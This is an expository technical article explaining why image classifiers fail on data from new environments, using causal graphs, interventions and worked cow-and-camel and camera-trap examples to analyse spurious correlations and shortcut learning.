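# Out-of-domain generalisation as intervention on the environment: the causal account of spurious correlations in image classifiers

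## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "coyote" or "bobcat". Engineers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Out-of-domain generalisation is the ability of the trained classifier to stay accurate on pictures from a place, camera or hospital that supplied none of the training examples. Many classifiers lack this ability. The causal account traces this failure to how the training pictures were collected. Some circumstance of their collection linked an object's surroundings to its label, the classifier learned to use that link, and the link no longer holds in a new place.

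In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the failure with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera is fixed, so its background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the frame. They used 57,868 images in 15 animal classes from 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest, a region small enough for the same species to appear throughout. They trained on ten locations, kept nine others only for testing, and used the last to help decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added a change of season to the comparison.

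The classifier was Inception-v3, a neural network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rates were these:

| Test pictures | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Crop, counting a burst of frames as correct if any one frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% |

Cropping cuts the gap in error between new and familiar locations from 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error at new locations is still more than double the error at familiar ones. The scenery outside the crop therefore seems to cause some of the gap. It is hard to tell how much, because cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large scene. The crop still includes the lighting, the camera's angle and some ground around the animal.

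Beery and colleagues checked some more ordinary explanations for the gap in accuracy. They thought the mix of species was an unlikely cause because it was similar overall in the two test sets, although it differed a good deal between individual locations. Using more pictures per location helped little. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten made no clear difference either, though they expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten.

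*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the fixed backgrounds, which models learn to exploit. This is plausible, but the 2018 classification tests can't establish it, because none of them put the same animal in front of a different background. The closest evidence in the original paper is an anecdote about a commercial tagging service. The service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cattle on a pasture, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal.

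These error rates and the network that produced them are out of date, but the pattern has persisted. Fergus reports a later experiment on Canadian park images in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. Practitioners responded by splitting the task between two models. A detector, which works fairly well at new sites, finds the animal, and a second model identifies the species from the cropped image. Even so, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) found in *SatoyamaCT* that, with all four pretrained models they tried, one of three Japanese regions was 16 to 27 percentage points harder than the average of the other two when it supplied no training data.

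In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological images and names, at 546 camera traps without training it on data from those sites. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy at individual sites, which is why *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for testing models at unseen locations before deployment.

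### Training, testing and environments

Write X for a picture, Y for its label and f for the classifier. The training distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and label in the conditions that produced the training data. The test distribution does the same for the conditions of the test. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, and the risk of f is its expected penalty, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average penalty on the n examples at hand:

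(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik treats it as one of two principles for estimating a function from data. ERM is justified by the fact that the average over a large sample comes close to the expectation over the distribution it was drawn from. This gives no guarantee for any other distribution. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new pictures from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on pictures from a different one. In the 2018 study, these were about 81% and 59% for whole pictures.

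An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which people collect images, with its own distribution Pᵉ(X, Y), where e names the environment. A camera location or a hospital is an environment, and a stretch of time at one location can be one too. Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on all labelled pictures a camera had taken so far and tested it on the next period. Across twenty cameras, plain retraining averaged 53.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model without retraining. They attribute the lower accuracy to scarce and imbalanced training data, together with shifts in both backgrounds and animal populations.

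*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the task using two sets of environments, those that supply training data and the larger set of all environments in which the classifier may have to work. Out-of-domain generalisation means low risk in the environments that supplied no training data. Its difficulty depends on how closely those environments resemble the training environments.

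Domain adaptation is a related but easier task. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it as allowing access to unlabelled pictures from the target environment, while domain generalisation allows no access to the target. A biologist who can first leave a camera running at the new site for a month faces a domain adaptation problem. Access does not guarantee success. Beery and colleagues extended one adaptation method to their many locations and saw no improvement over the plain classifier.

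A picture's core features belong to the labelled object, such as the shape of a cow. The environment determines its nuisance features, such as background, lighting and viewpoint. A spurious correlation is an association between nuisance features and the label that holds in some environments but not others. In the usual example, which Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) repeats, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand learns to treat any animal on grass as a cow.

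The same article describes a more serious case, in which a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images responded to chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

Researchers commonly sort differences between a source distribution S and a target distribution T into three types. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi et al., 2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) both use this division.

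- Covariate shift: different pictures occur, but a given picture keeps its label. P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), while P_S(Y | X) = P_T(Y | X).
- Label shift, or prior shift: the classes change in frequency, but each class looks the same. P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y), while P_S(X | Y) = P_T(X | Y).
- Concept shift: the same picture goes with a different label, or with different odds. P_S(Y | X) ≠ P_T(Y | X).

The Japanese camera traps show both covariate shift and label shift. Inoshita and colleagues trained a model on daytime colour pictures and tested it on infrared night pictures of sika deer alone, and it recognised 63% of them. This is close to a pure covariate shift. The regions also differ in which animals are common, with raccoon dogs dominating one and sika deer and wild boar another, so there is label shift as well. Concept shift would arise if two teams defined the boundary between similar classes differently.

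A spurious correlation fits this scheme awkwardly because the same change can count as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which part of the picture a rule uses. Suppose that cows appear in 90% of the grassy pictures in the training data and in 50% of those from a new environment. Anyone can still tell from the whole picture whether it contains a cow, so P(Y | X) is unchanged and this is covariate shift. But for a rule that uses only the grass, the probability of "cow" drops from 0.9 to 0.5, which is concept shift. The formulas also don't represent why grass and cows went together in the first place, or what would separate them.

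### Causes, conditioning and intervention

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that neither a distribution nor the laws of probability determine how that distribution would change if someone altered the conditions behind it. Working that out requires causal assumptions, and a structural causal model is a way of writing them down. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term for everything the model omits. The equations are autonomous, meaning that someone can change one without changing the others. A causal graph represents the same model with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, but leaves out the exact form of the equations.

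The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small example, about a woman named Cheryl who sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency without noticing it. The deficiency (K) is present on 20% of days. It makes her likely to eat a banana (B) and likely to get a migraine (M). Each happens with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. Bananas have no effect on migraines. The graph is

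B ← K → M

Here K is a confounder, a common cause of B and M. The route from B to M through K is a backdoor path, meaning a path from B to M that starts with an arrow pointing into B. As Pearl explains, backdoor paths carry spurious association, while paths that follow the arrows from B to M would carry any real effect of B. This graph has no paths of the second kind.

Conditioning on B = 1 means looking only at the days on which Cheryl happened to eat a banana. She eats one on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and she is deficient on 69% of those days (0.18 / 0.26). The probability of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days with a banana (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1), compared with about 0.12 on days without one. Eating a banana predicts a migraine because Cheryl is more likely to eat one when she is deficient.

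Setting B = 1 is a different operation, which Pearl writes do(B = 1). In the model, it means replacing the equation for B with the constant 1, which removes the arrow from K to B and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose a colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana every morning. Her eating a banana is now unrelated to her potassium, which is still low on 20% of days, so the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 under do(B = 0). Randomised trials aim for the same effect by using a coin flip to assign a drug, so that the usual reasons for taking it no longer affect who takes it.

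The example can also be treated as a prediction problem. On ordinary days, when Cheryl chooses her own breakfast, the rule "migraine if and only if banana" is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for never predicting a migraine. Once the colleague starts handing out bananas, the rule predicts a migraine every day and is right only 26% of the time. A rule based on a potassium test would be right 90% of the time in both cases. Testing the banana rule only on ordinary days would not reveal that it fails when the colleague hands out bananas.

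Someone who records bananas and migraines but has never heard of potassium cannot tell from those records, however many there are, whether bananas cause migraines. The same records would come from a world in which bananas do provoke migraines, with probability 0.65 after a banana and 0.12 without one. In that world do(B = 1) gives 0.65, while in Cheryl's it gives 0.26. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable if the observed distribution determines it, given the assumptions in the graph. If the observer also measures K, and is right about the graph, the effect of the banana becomes identifiable. The observer can compare days with the same potassium level, then average over how often each level occurs. Holding K fixed in this way blocks the backdoor path. The graph remains an assumption, and Pearl insists that every causal conclusion rests on at least one assumption that observational data cannot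 test.

Training pictures put an image classifier in a similar position. A cow's shape goes with the label "cow" on both a pasture and a beach, while grass goes with the label only where the pictures collected happened to show the two together. ERM rewards using either. The problem is to determine which relation between image and label still holds when the environment changes, and how a classifier can learn it from data that also contain relations that do not.

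## How causal graphs represent environments, hidden confounders and images

Applying Pearl's tools to image classification requires choosing which variables to include in the causal graph and which way the arrows between them point. Researchers have chosen differently, and each choice implies that a different relation between image and label stays the same when the environment changes. A method built for one graph can therefore fail on data generated according to another.

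### Causes, effects and differences between populations

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, considered the simplest case, in which one of two variables, X and Y, causes the other. They assumed that the process turning cause into effect does not depend on how often each value of the cause occurs, so the process and these frequencies can each change without the other. They used the term "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effect.

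On that assumption, a change in the inputs is a covariate shift if X causes the label Y, and P(Y | X) stays stable. If Y causes X, a change in class frequencies is a label shift. P(X | Y) is then the stable quantity, and the new P(Y | X) follows from Bayes' rule:

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P′(Y) / P′(X)

Their example of anticausal prediction is recognising a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this work, reports that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than the reverse.

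The 2012 analysis assumes that there are no hidden confounders, but a hidden confounder is what links cows to grass. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) allow for hidden confounders in *External Validity*. They ask when an experimental result from one population also holds in another, a property they call transportability. They use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from S into a variable means that the two populations may differ in the equation for that variable or in the distribution of its background term. Omitting the arrow means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If S points to every variable, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

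They illustrate this with a treatment tested in Los Angeles, for use in New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in age, one can take the effect measured in each age group and reweight it by New York's ages. Suppose the researchers instead recorded language skill, which reflects age but has no influence on the treatment or its outcome. The average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but acquire the skill earlier, but it may not if they are older. The researchers can't tell from the recorded skill levels which case holds, so they need causal knowledge from elsewhere to choose the right calculation. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a result carries over, once someone has supplied the causal diagram.

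Schölkopf and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this approach because it expresses every invariance as a conditional independence. They wanted a separate way to represent a mechanism that keeps the same function while its noise changes. The 2014 definition still uses the same kind of arrow whether the noise or the function changes. A new camera with a noisier sensor and a new country with different scenery would each get an arrow from S into the image, even though the camera changes much less.

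### A hidden cause of landscape and animal

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, drew a graph for images with a hidden confounder in it:

d ← c → y

d → h_d → x ← h_y ← y

Let x be the image, y its label and d the domain, which in the main example is the landscape. The hidden confounder c could be the country where the picture was taken. The country influences both the landscape (c → d) and which animals live there (c → y). The landscape determines nuisance features h_d, such as background colours and textures, and the animal determines core features h_y, such as its shape. Both sets of features affect the image.

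No arrow connects d and y. They are associated only through the backdoor path d ← c → y, and h_d is also associated with y because it depends on d. A classifier trained with ERM is therefore likely to use h_d as well as h_y.

The country where a picture was taken can serve as the environment variable if it is recorded, but is a hidden confounder if it is not. Ilse and colleagues take their version of the cow-and-camel example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which treats countries as the environments. In its illustration, 80% of cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's.

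Suppose two countries, A and B, each supply half of the training pictures. Every picture shows either a cow or a camel, on either grass or sand. Cows are 90% of the animals in A and 10% in B. Grass is the background in 90% of A's pictures and 10% of B's. Within each country, the background is independent of the animal. In A, for instance, 90% of the animals on grass are cows, and so are 90% of those on sand. Training a classifier on A alone would therefore give it no link between grass and cows to learn, but pooling the pictures from both countries creates one.

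In the pooled data, 90% of the grassy pictures come from A. The probability of a cow given grass is an average over countries, weighted by how likely each country is once we know there is grass:

p(y | d) = Σ_c p(c | d) · p(y | c)

P(cow | grass) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose that somebody assigns backgrounds by coin flip, physically moving animals if necessary. This removes the arrow from c to d, so grass no longer reveals anything about the country. The weights go back to the overall shares of the two countries:

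p(y | do(d)) = Σ_c p(c) · p(y | c) = p(y)

P(cow | do(grass)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Finally, suppose the animals stay where they are but the countries swap backgrounds, so that grass appears in 10% of A's pictures and 90% of B's. Only 10% of grassy pictures now come from A, so P(cow | grass) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In a selection diagram, this change is an arrow from S into d, because it alters how a country determines its landscape.

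Add a shape detector that is right 75% of the time for both animals, wherever the picture comes from and whatever the background.

| | Training data | Backgrounds assigned by coin flip | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(cow given grass) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of "cow if grass, camel if sand" | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Accuracy of the shape detector | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| P(cow given grass and a "cow" from the detector) | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

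The last row combines the two clues. Even for pictures with the same background and apparent shape, the probability of a cow ranges from 0.93 to 0.40. After the coin flips, the probability is 0.75, because only the shape still carries information.

The coin flips leave the overall share of cows at one half. A real new country could have different animals as well as different scenery, so do(d) models only one kind of change. It describes a world in which surroundings no longer carry information about the label, and the goal is the classifier that would be best in that world.

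### Setting the landscape, its visible features or the image

Ilse and colleagues also consider intervening on h_d. They illustrate do(d) with taking a cow to a desert, and do(h_d) with bringing sand to a pasture. After do(h_d), the landscape is still correlated with the animal, since the arrow from country to landscape is intact. But the landscape no longer affects the picture, so the features set by the intervention carry no information about the label, and p(y | do(h_d)) = p(y) as well.

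For a classifier that receives only the image, the two interventions can produce the same training data, but only if the intervention covers every visible effect of the landscape. Putting sand under a cow does little good if the light still reveals the pasture. Both interventions also have to happen before the picture is taken, although Ilse and colleagues argue that random changes to finished pictures can sometimes imitate do(h_d).

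In this graph, intervening on the image itself does not affect the label, because no arrow leads from x to y. Replacing the picture file does not change which animal was in the field. Therefore p(y | do(x)) = p(y), which is 0.5 for every picture in the example. This quantity is stable, but it cannot help tell cows from camels. It is useful only in graphs where the image affects the label.

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, drew such a graph:

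Z ← C → Y

Z → X_Z → X ← X_F ← F

X → Y

The hidden confounder C affects both the nuisance factors Z, such as background and viewpoint, and the label Y. The nuisance factors determine the features X_Z, and a separate variable F determines the object's core features X_F. Together, these features make up the image X. This graph differs from that of Ilse and colleagues mainly in having an arrow from X to Y. F has no direct arrow to Y because the image is assumed to contain everything about the object that matters for the label.

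This creates a path, Z → X → Y, which seems to make the background a cause of the label. Mao and colleagues reply that a directed path is necessary for a causal effect but not sufficient. That is correct, since an annotator who ignores the background will give the same label whatever the background is. But this follows from the annotator's rule, which the arrows do not represent.

They argue for C by elimination. They estimated nuisance factors in ImageNet photographs and found that these alone could predict the label up to eight times better than chance. They reason that backgrounds don't cause labels and rule out a common effect, so there must be a common cause. The measurement isn't clean enough to fully support this argument, because their estimator uses whole pictures and some of what they measure as background may come from the object.

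In this graph, the only backdoor path from X to Y runs through X_Z, Z and C. An ideal intervention on Z removes the arrow from C to Z, which closes that path. The conditional probability P(Y | X) then equals the causal effect P(Y | do(X)), and ERM on data from this intervention learns the causal relation.

### A switch between environments

Neither of these graphs marks what differs between the training environment and a new one. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, with Bareinboim among the authors, added the S node from selection diagrams:

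S → X ← U_X

X ← U_XY → Y

X → Y

U_X stands for hidden nuisance factors such as the background. U_XY is a hidden "concept vector" that covers whatever produces both the object's core features and its label. S selects the rule for assembling images. S = 0 selects the training environment's rule, which might pair waterbirds with water, and S = 1 selects a different rule, which might pair them with land. The only arrow from S goes to the image, because the graph assumes that the labelling process and the distribution of concepts are the same in both environments, while the nuisance factors and the way they combine with objects may change.

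They then prove three propositions. According to the first, P(Y | X) differs between the environments. This follows from how conditioning works on a common effect, or collider. Two coin flips are independent, but if you learn that at least one came up tails, then seeing heads on one tells you the other is tails. The image is a common effect of S and U_XY. Among pictures that look the same, knowing which environment a picture came from therefore gives information about the concept behind it, and so about its label:

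P(y | x, s) = Σ_u P(u | x, s) · P(y | x, u)

Here u is a value of U_XY. The first factor on the right depends on s, so the sum can too. The graph shows only that P(Y | X) may differ between environments. If the labeller used only the picture, the second factor would not involve u, and P(Y | X) would be the same in every environment.

The second proposition concerns P(Y | do(X)). Setting the image from outside removes every arrow into X, including the one from S. The concept keeps its overall distribution, because an image that someone has imposed reveals nothing about it:

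P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(u) · P(y | x, u)

By assumption, both factors are the same in the two environments, so P(Y | do(X)) is too. But by the third proposition, P(X, Y) alone does not determine P(Y | do(X)).

Mao and colleagues propose using P(Y | do(X)) in place of the new environment's own P(Y | X). This substitute is stable, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Its accuracy depends on how much the image itself determines the label.

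The direct arrow from U_XY to Y also needs some defence. It is described as the annotator's conceptual understanding of, say, a waterbird, but an annotator who sees only the picture can learn about this particular bird only through the picture. A direct arrow makes more sense if the annotator has other information, such as a note saying where the photographer stood. The assumption that the distribution of concepts is fixed is also restrictive. It fits the cow-and-camel example, where the backgrounds are swapped and the animals stay the same, but not a move from country A to country B, where the animals differ.

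### Whether the label causes the image

The graphs differ in the direction of the arrow between image and label. Ilse and colleagues draw it from label to image, and so call predicting the label y from the image x anticausal. Mao and colleagues (2022) reverse the arrow "on purpose" because, in their view, images cause labels through human annotation.

*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) uses hypothetical interventions to argue that the causal arrow runs from label to image. Changing the class of the object in an image almost certainly changes the image, but changing the image need not change the class. Likewise, a disease causes lesions, which alter a scan. The paper accepts that the arrow is reversed when the label is the emotion a picture evokes in a viewer, but considers such tasks rare.

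This argument holds for the animal in the field but not for the entry in the data file, since correcting a typing error in the label column changes no photograph. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) treats the image and the label as effects of the same hidden factors, so neither causes the other. A photographer labels an object by its shape and texture, and the camera records the same shape and texture in the image. A doctor might base the diagnosis on a laboratory test that is missing from the image data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the same structure in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*. Core factors cause the label, core and non-core factors together cause the image, and the association between the two kinds of factor varies across environments. They leave open whether this association comes from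 a confounder, from one kind of factor causing the other, or from something else.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) includes two labels in its causal graph: a true class that may cause the features, and a recorded label that an annotator assigns. Its independence results hold whichever one we treat as the label. I think this resolves much of the dispute, since the two sides are often talking about different variables.

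Any remaining difference between the countries matters most for unclear pictures. Suppose a blurry picture could show either a cow or a camel. If annotators label it from the picture alone, it should get the same label in both countries, so P(Y | X) is stable. If the label comes from a ranger who saw the animal, the same picture probably shows a cow in A and a camel in B, so P(Y | X) differs between them.

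The shape detector shows what this does to the possible invariances. Its accuracy is 75% in both countries, but most other facts about it change with the share of cows:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| P(detector outputs "cow" given a cow) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(cow given that the detector outputs "cow") | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| P(detector outputs "cow") | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each row corresponds to an invariance that some method enforces. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, match these invariances to three graphs. In their conditions, φ(X) is the set of features that a model extracts, E is the environment variable and ⊥ means "is independent of". If the label causes the image, they require φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, as in the first row. If features cause the label and a hidden confounder affects those features, they require Y ⊥ E | φ(X), as in the second. If a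 hidden confounder affects the label and, by another route, some of the features, they require φ(X) ⊥ E, as in the third. In this example, a method that enforced either of the last two conditions would reject the shape detector, the only reliable clue.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that when labels generate inputs, P(X | Y) can be perfectly stable while the best P(Y | X) changes with class frequencies, so strictly requiring a constant P(Y | X) prevents the classifier from adapting. For whole images, even P(X | Y) cannot be expected to stay stable. In one of two contrasting graphs in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), the label and the environment both cause the image, so P(Y | X) can vary between environments. In the cow-and-camel example, the distribution of shape given the animal stays fixed, while the distribution of background given the animal changes.

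When the image causes the label, P(Y | X) is stable across environments only if any unobserved causes of the label keep the same relation to the image. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that an outcome's distribution given all its causes can be invariant while its distribution given only the observed causes is not. This could happen if annotators know which country an image comes from and that knowledge affects their labels.

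Veitch and others published a similar theorem about nuisance features in 2021, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates. Suppose a classifier f would give the same output for a picture if the nuisance factor Z had been different. If the label Y causes the image X, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If the image causes the label, and Y and Z are confounded but the sample was not selected on them, then f(X) ⊥ Z. The shape detector meets the first condition but fails the second in the pooled training data, where it outputs "cow" for 66% of grassy pictures and 34% of sandy ones, because more of the animals on grass than on sand are cows.

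### What data can test

A causal graph has testable consequences when it implies that some recorded variables are independent, perhaps after conditioning on others. Pearl and Bareinboim find these independences with a rule called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or a common cause on that path. A collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, also blocks the path unless the set contains the collider or one of its effects. If a set blocks every path between two variables, they must be independent given that set.

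The cow-and-camel graph can be tested only if the country is recorded. Conditioning on c blocks the path d ← c → y, so animal and background should be independent within each country. If cows in country A stood on grass more often than camels there did, the graph would be missing a connection. Images and labels alone are also not enough to test the direction of the arrow between image and label, because a graph of two connected variables implies no independence whichever way the arrow points.

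Extra assumptions can help identify which variable is the cause. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues describe a model in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. Apart from special cases, this model fits a pair of numerical variables in at most one direction. Images are much harder, and in 2022 *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* described methods for discovering causal graphs as unable to handle them.

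Published results for numerical prediction provide some indirect evidence. On the 2012 account, extra unlabelled inputs should help only when the label causes the input or the two share a hidden cause. Schölkopf and colleagues re-examined these results and found that unlabelled data reduced error in all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016), with no significant gain in nine causal ones (p = 0.65). They classified the data sets by their own judgement. Because a hidden common cause predicts the same benefit as an anticausal arrow, this check could not determine the direction of the arrow between label and image in confounded data.

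Behnam and Wang are more optimistic about data from several environments. Their method measures how badly a model violates each of the three invariances while it learns to predict, and favours the one the model can satisfy without losing accuracy. It recovered the right graph in synthetic and partly synthetic data, where the true graph was known. But it chooses among only three candidate graphs, and it needs environments that differ in enough ways to separate them. It also assumes that environments act through hidden confounders and do not change how X and Y are causally related. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the true graph, so the method's choice can't be checked against it.

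Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that the spurious correlation comes from conditioning on a common effect rather than from a hidden common cause. Their experimental argument is weak. They reason that with a hidden common cause, the effect of the core features on the label would be unconfounded and a model should generalise, yet a model trained on digits with misleading colours failed to. But that model could also see the colours, so we would expect it to fail even with a hidden common cause.

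The correlation between animals and backgrounds could still come from how the pictures were selected. Suppose that cows, camels, grass and sand are all equally common and that an animal's background is independent of its species. A collector keeps 82% of the typical pictures (cows on grass and camels on sand) and 18% of the others. The collection has the same proportions of the four combinations as the pooled pictures from A and B, so no statistic of animals and backgrounds could show whether the correlation came from selection or pooling.

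But they respond differently to intervention. If someone assigns backgrounds by coin flip in the field and the collector chooses as before, 82% of the grassy pictures kept will still show cows. Changing the backgrounds after the collector has chosen lowers the figure to 50%. The effect of adjustment can also depend on the graph. Qin and colleagues show that conditioning on the nuisance feature blocks the misleading path in their graph but opens one in the hidden-cause graph they reject.

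Data from several environments can also test whether a relation is stable among them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, Wald and colleagues suspect a spurious correlation. Their graph has no hidden variables and no arrow from environment to label. Without that last assumption, the suspicion may be wrong, since the shape detector fails the same test between A and B only because cows are more common in A. The test also cannot show whether the relation holds in a hospital that supplied no data. That depends on the absence of an arrow from S, which cannot be checked with the training data.

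## Why a classifier with high accuracy relies on shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as labelling every animal on grass a cow. Sometimes a shortcut is the most accurate rule the training data allow, so ordinary training finds it. But neural networks also learn shortcuts when the object alone is enough to determine every label. This is harder to explain, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms since 2020.

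### When the shortcut is the best rule available

In the pooled cow-and-camel pictures, 82% of the animals on grass are cows, so grass gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favour of a cow. The shape detector is right 75% of the time, so its output gives odds of 3 to 1. Because cows and camels are equally common overall and the detector's mistakes do not depend on the background, the odds multiply when the clues agree and divide when they conflict.

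| Background | Detector's output | Odds, cow to camel | P(cow) | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Cow | 13.7 to 1 | 0.93 | Cow |
| Grass | Camel | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | Cow |
| Sand | Cow | 1 to 1.5 | 0.40 | Camel |
| Sand | Camel | 1 to 13.7 | 0.07 | Camel |

Across the rows, the more likely label depends only on the background. The detector changes only how confident the classifier should be in that label. The most accurate rule for these data is therefore to go by the background alone, even though that rule fails once the countries swap backgrounds. More pictures from the same two countries would not help, since ERM with unlimited data would arrive at the same rule.

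When the shape and the background indicate different animals, the classifier follows the shape once the shape detector is right more than 82% of the time. The background still affects the probability of each animal unless the detector is never wrong. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the probability of the detected animal is 0.98 when the background agrees and 0.66 when it doesn't.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It measures a model's reliance on the background by the covariance between the label and the model's output when the input's core feature is replaced but its background is kept. The paper shows a trade-off between this covariance and the test loss, so relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on the training distribution.

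### Waterbirds

Core features sometimes predict the label well enough that a classifier doesn't need the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The bird's species determines the label. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

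A ResNet-50 image network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on these pictures using ERM, labelled every training picture correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test pictures. Its worst-group accuracy, measured on the combination of label and background where it did worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

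Waterbirds has no hidden confounder, because its makers chose each background based on the label. The lack of a confounder makes no difference to ERM, which uses only the observed frequencies. The test measures how a classifier performs when familiar birds and backgrounds occur in unusual combinations. This is only part of out-of-domain generalisation, since the test introduces no new kind of scenery.

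Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why the 60% is puzzling in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. If the core features s(X) determine the label, then P(Y | X) is the same in training and test, even if the background changes. The best rule for the training distribution therefore uses only the bird, and it is also the best rule elsewhere.

This holds for a classifier that recognises the birds perfectly, but a real network may not. A background that matches the bird 95% of the time provides evidence of 19 to 1, which is stronger than the evidence from the bird itself if the network recognises birds correctly less than 95% of the time. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for a method designed to protect the rare groups. The failure on Waterbirds could therefore still be partly due to the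 background being the stronger clue. Artificial data can rule this out, and most of the explanations below rely on such data.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues proposed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks learn the simplest predictive feature and ignore the rest. They defined a feature as simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of all negative ones, but the boundary needs six if the classes alternate in seven bands, or "slabs".

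"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a small network can learn to rely on a linear feature and neglect a more complex one that predicts the label equally well. The data in the proof has one linear feature, one three-slab feature, in which one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, and many features of pure noise. Either of the first two predicts the label perfectly. Early in training, each weight moves roughly in the direction of its feature's average correlation with the label. The linear feature moves its weights consistently in one direction, but the updates from the two outer slabs cancel. By the time the linear feature classifies the examples well, little error remains to drive learning of the three-slab feature.

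In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. One class combined zeros with cars and the other combined ones with trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Exchanging digits between test images disrupted their outputs, but exchanging vehicles had no effect. Ignoring the vehicles did not reduce the networks' accuracy because the digits predicted the class perfectly, whereas a network trained on the vehicles alone reached only 95.4%.

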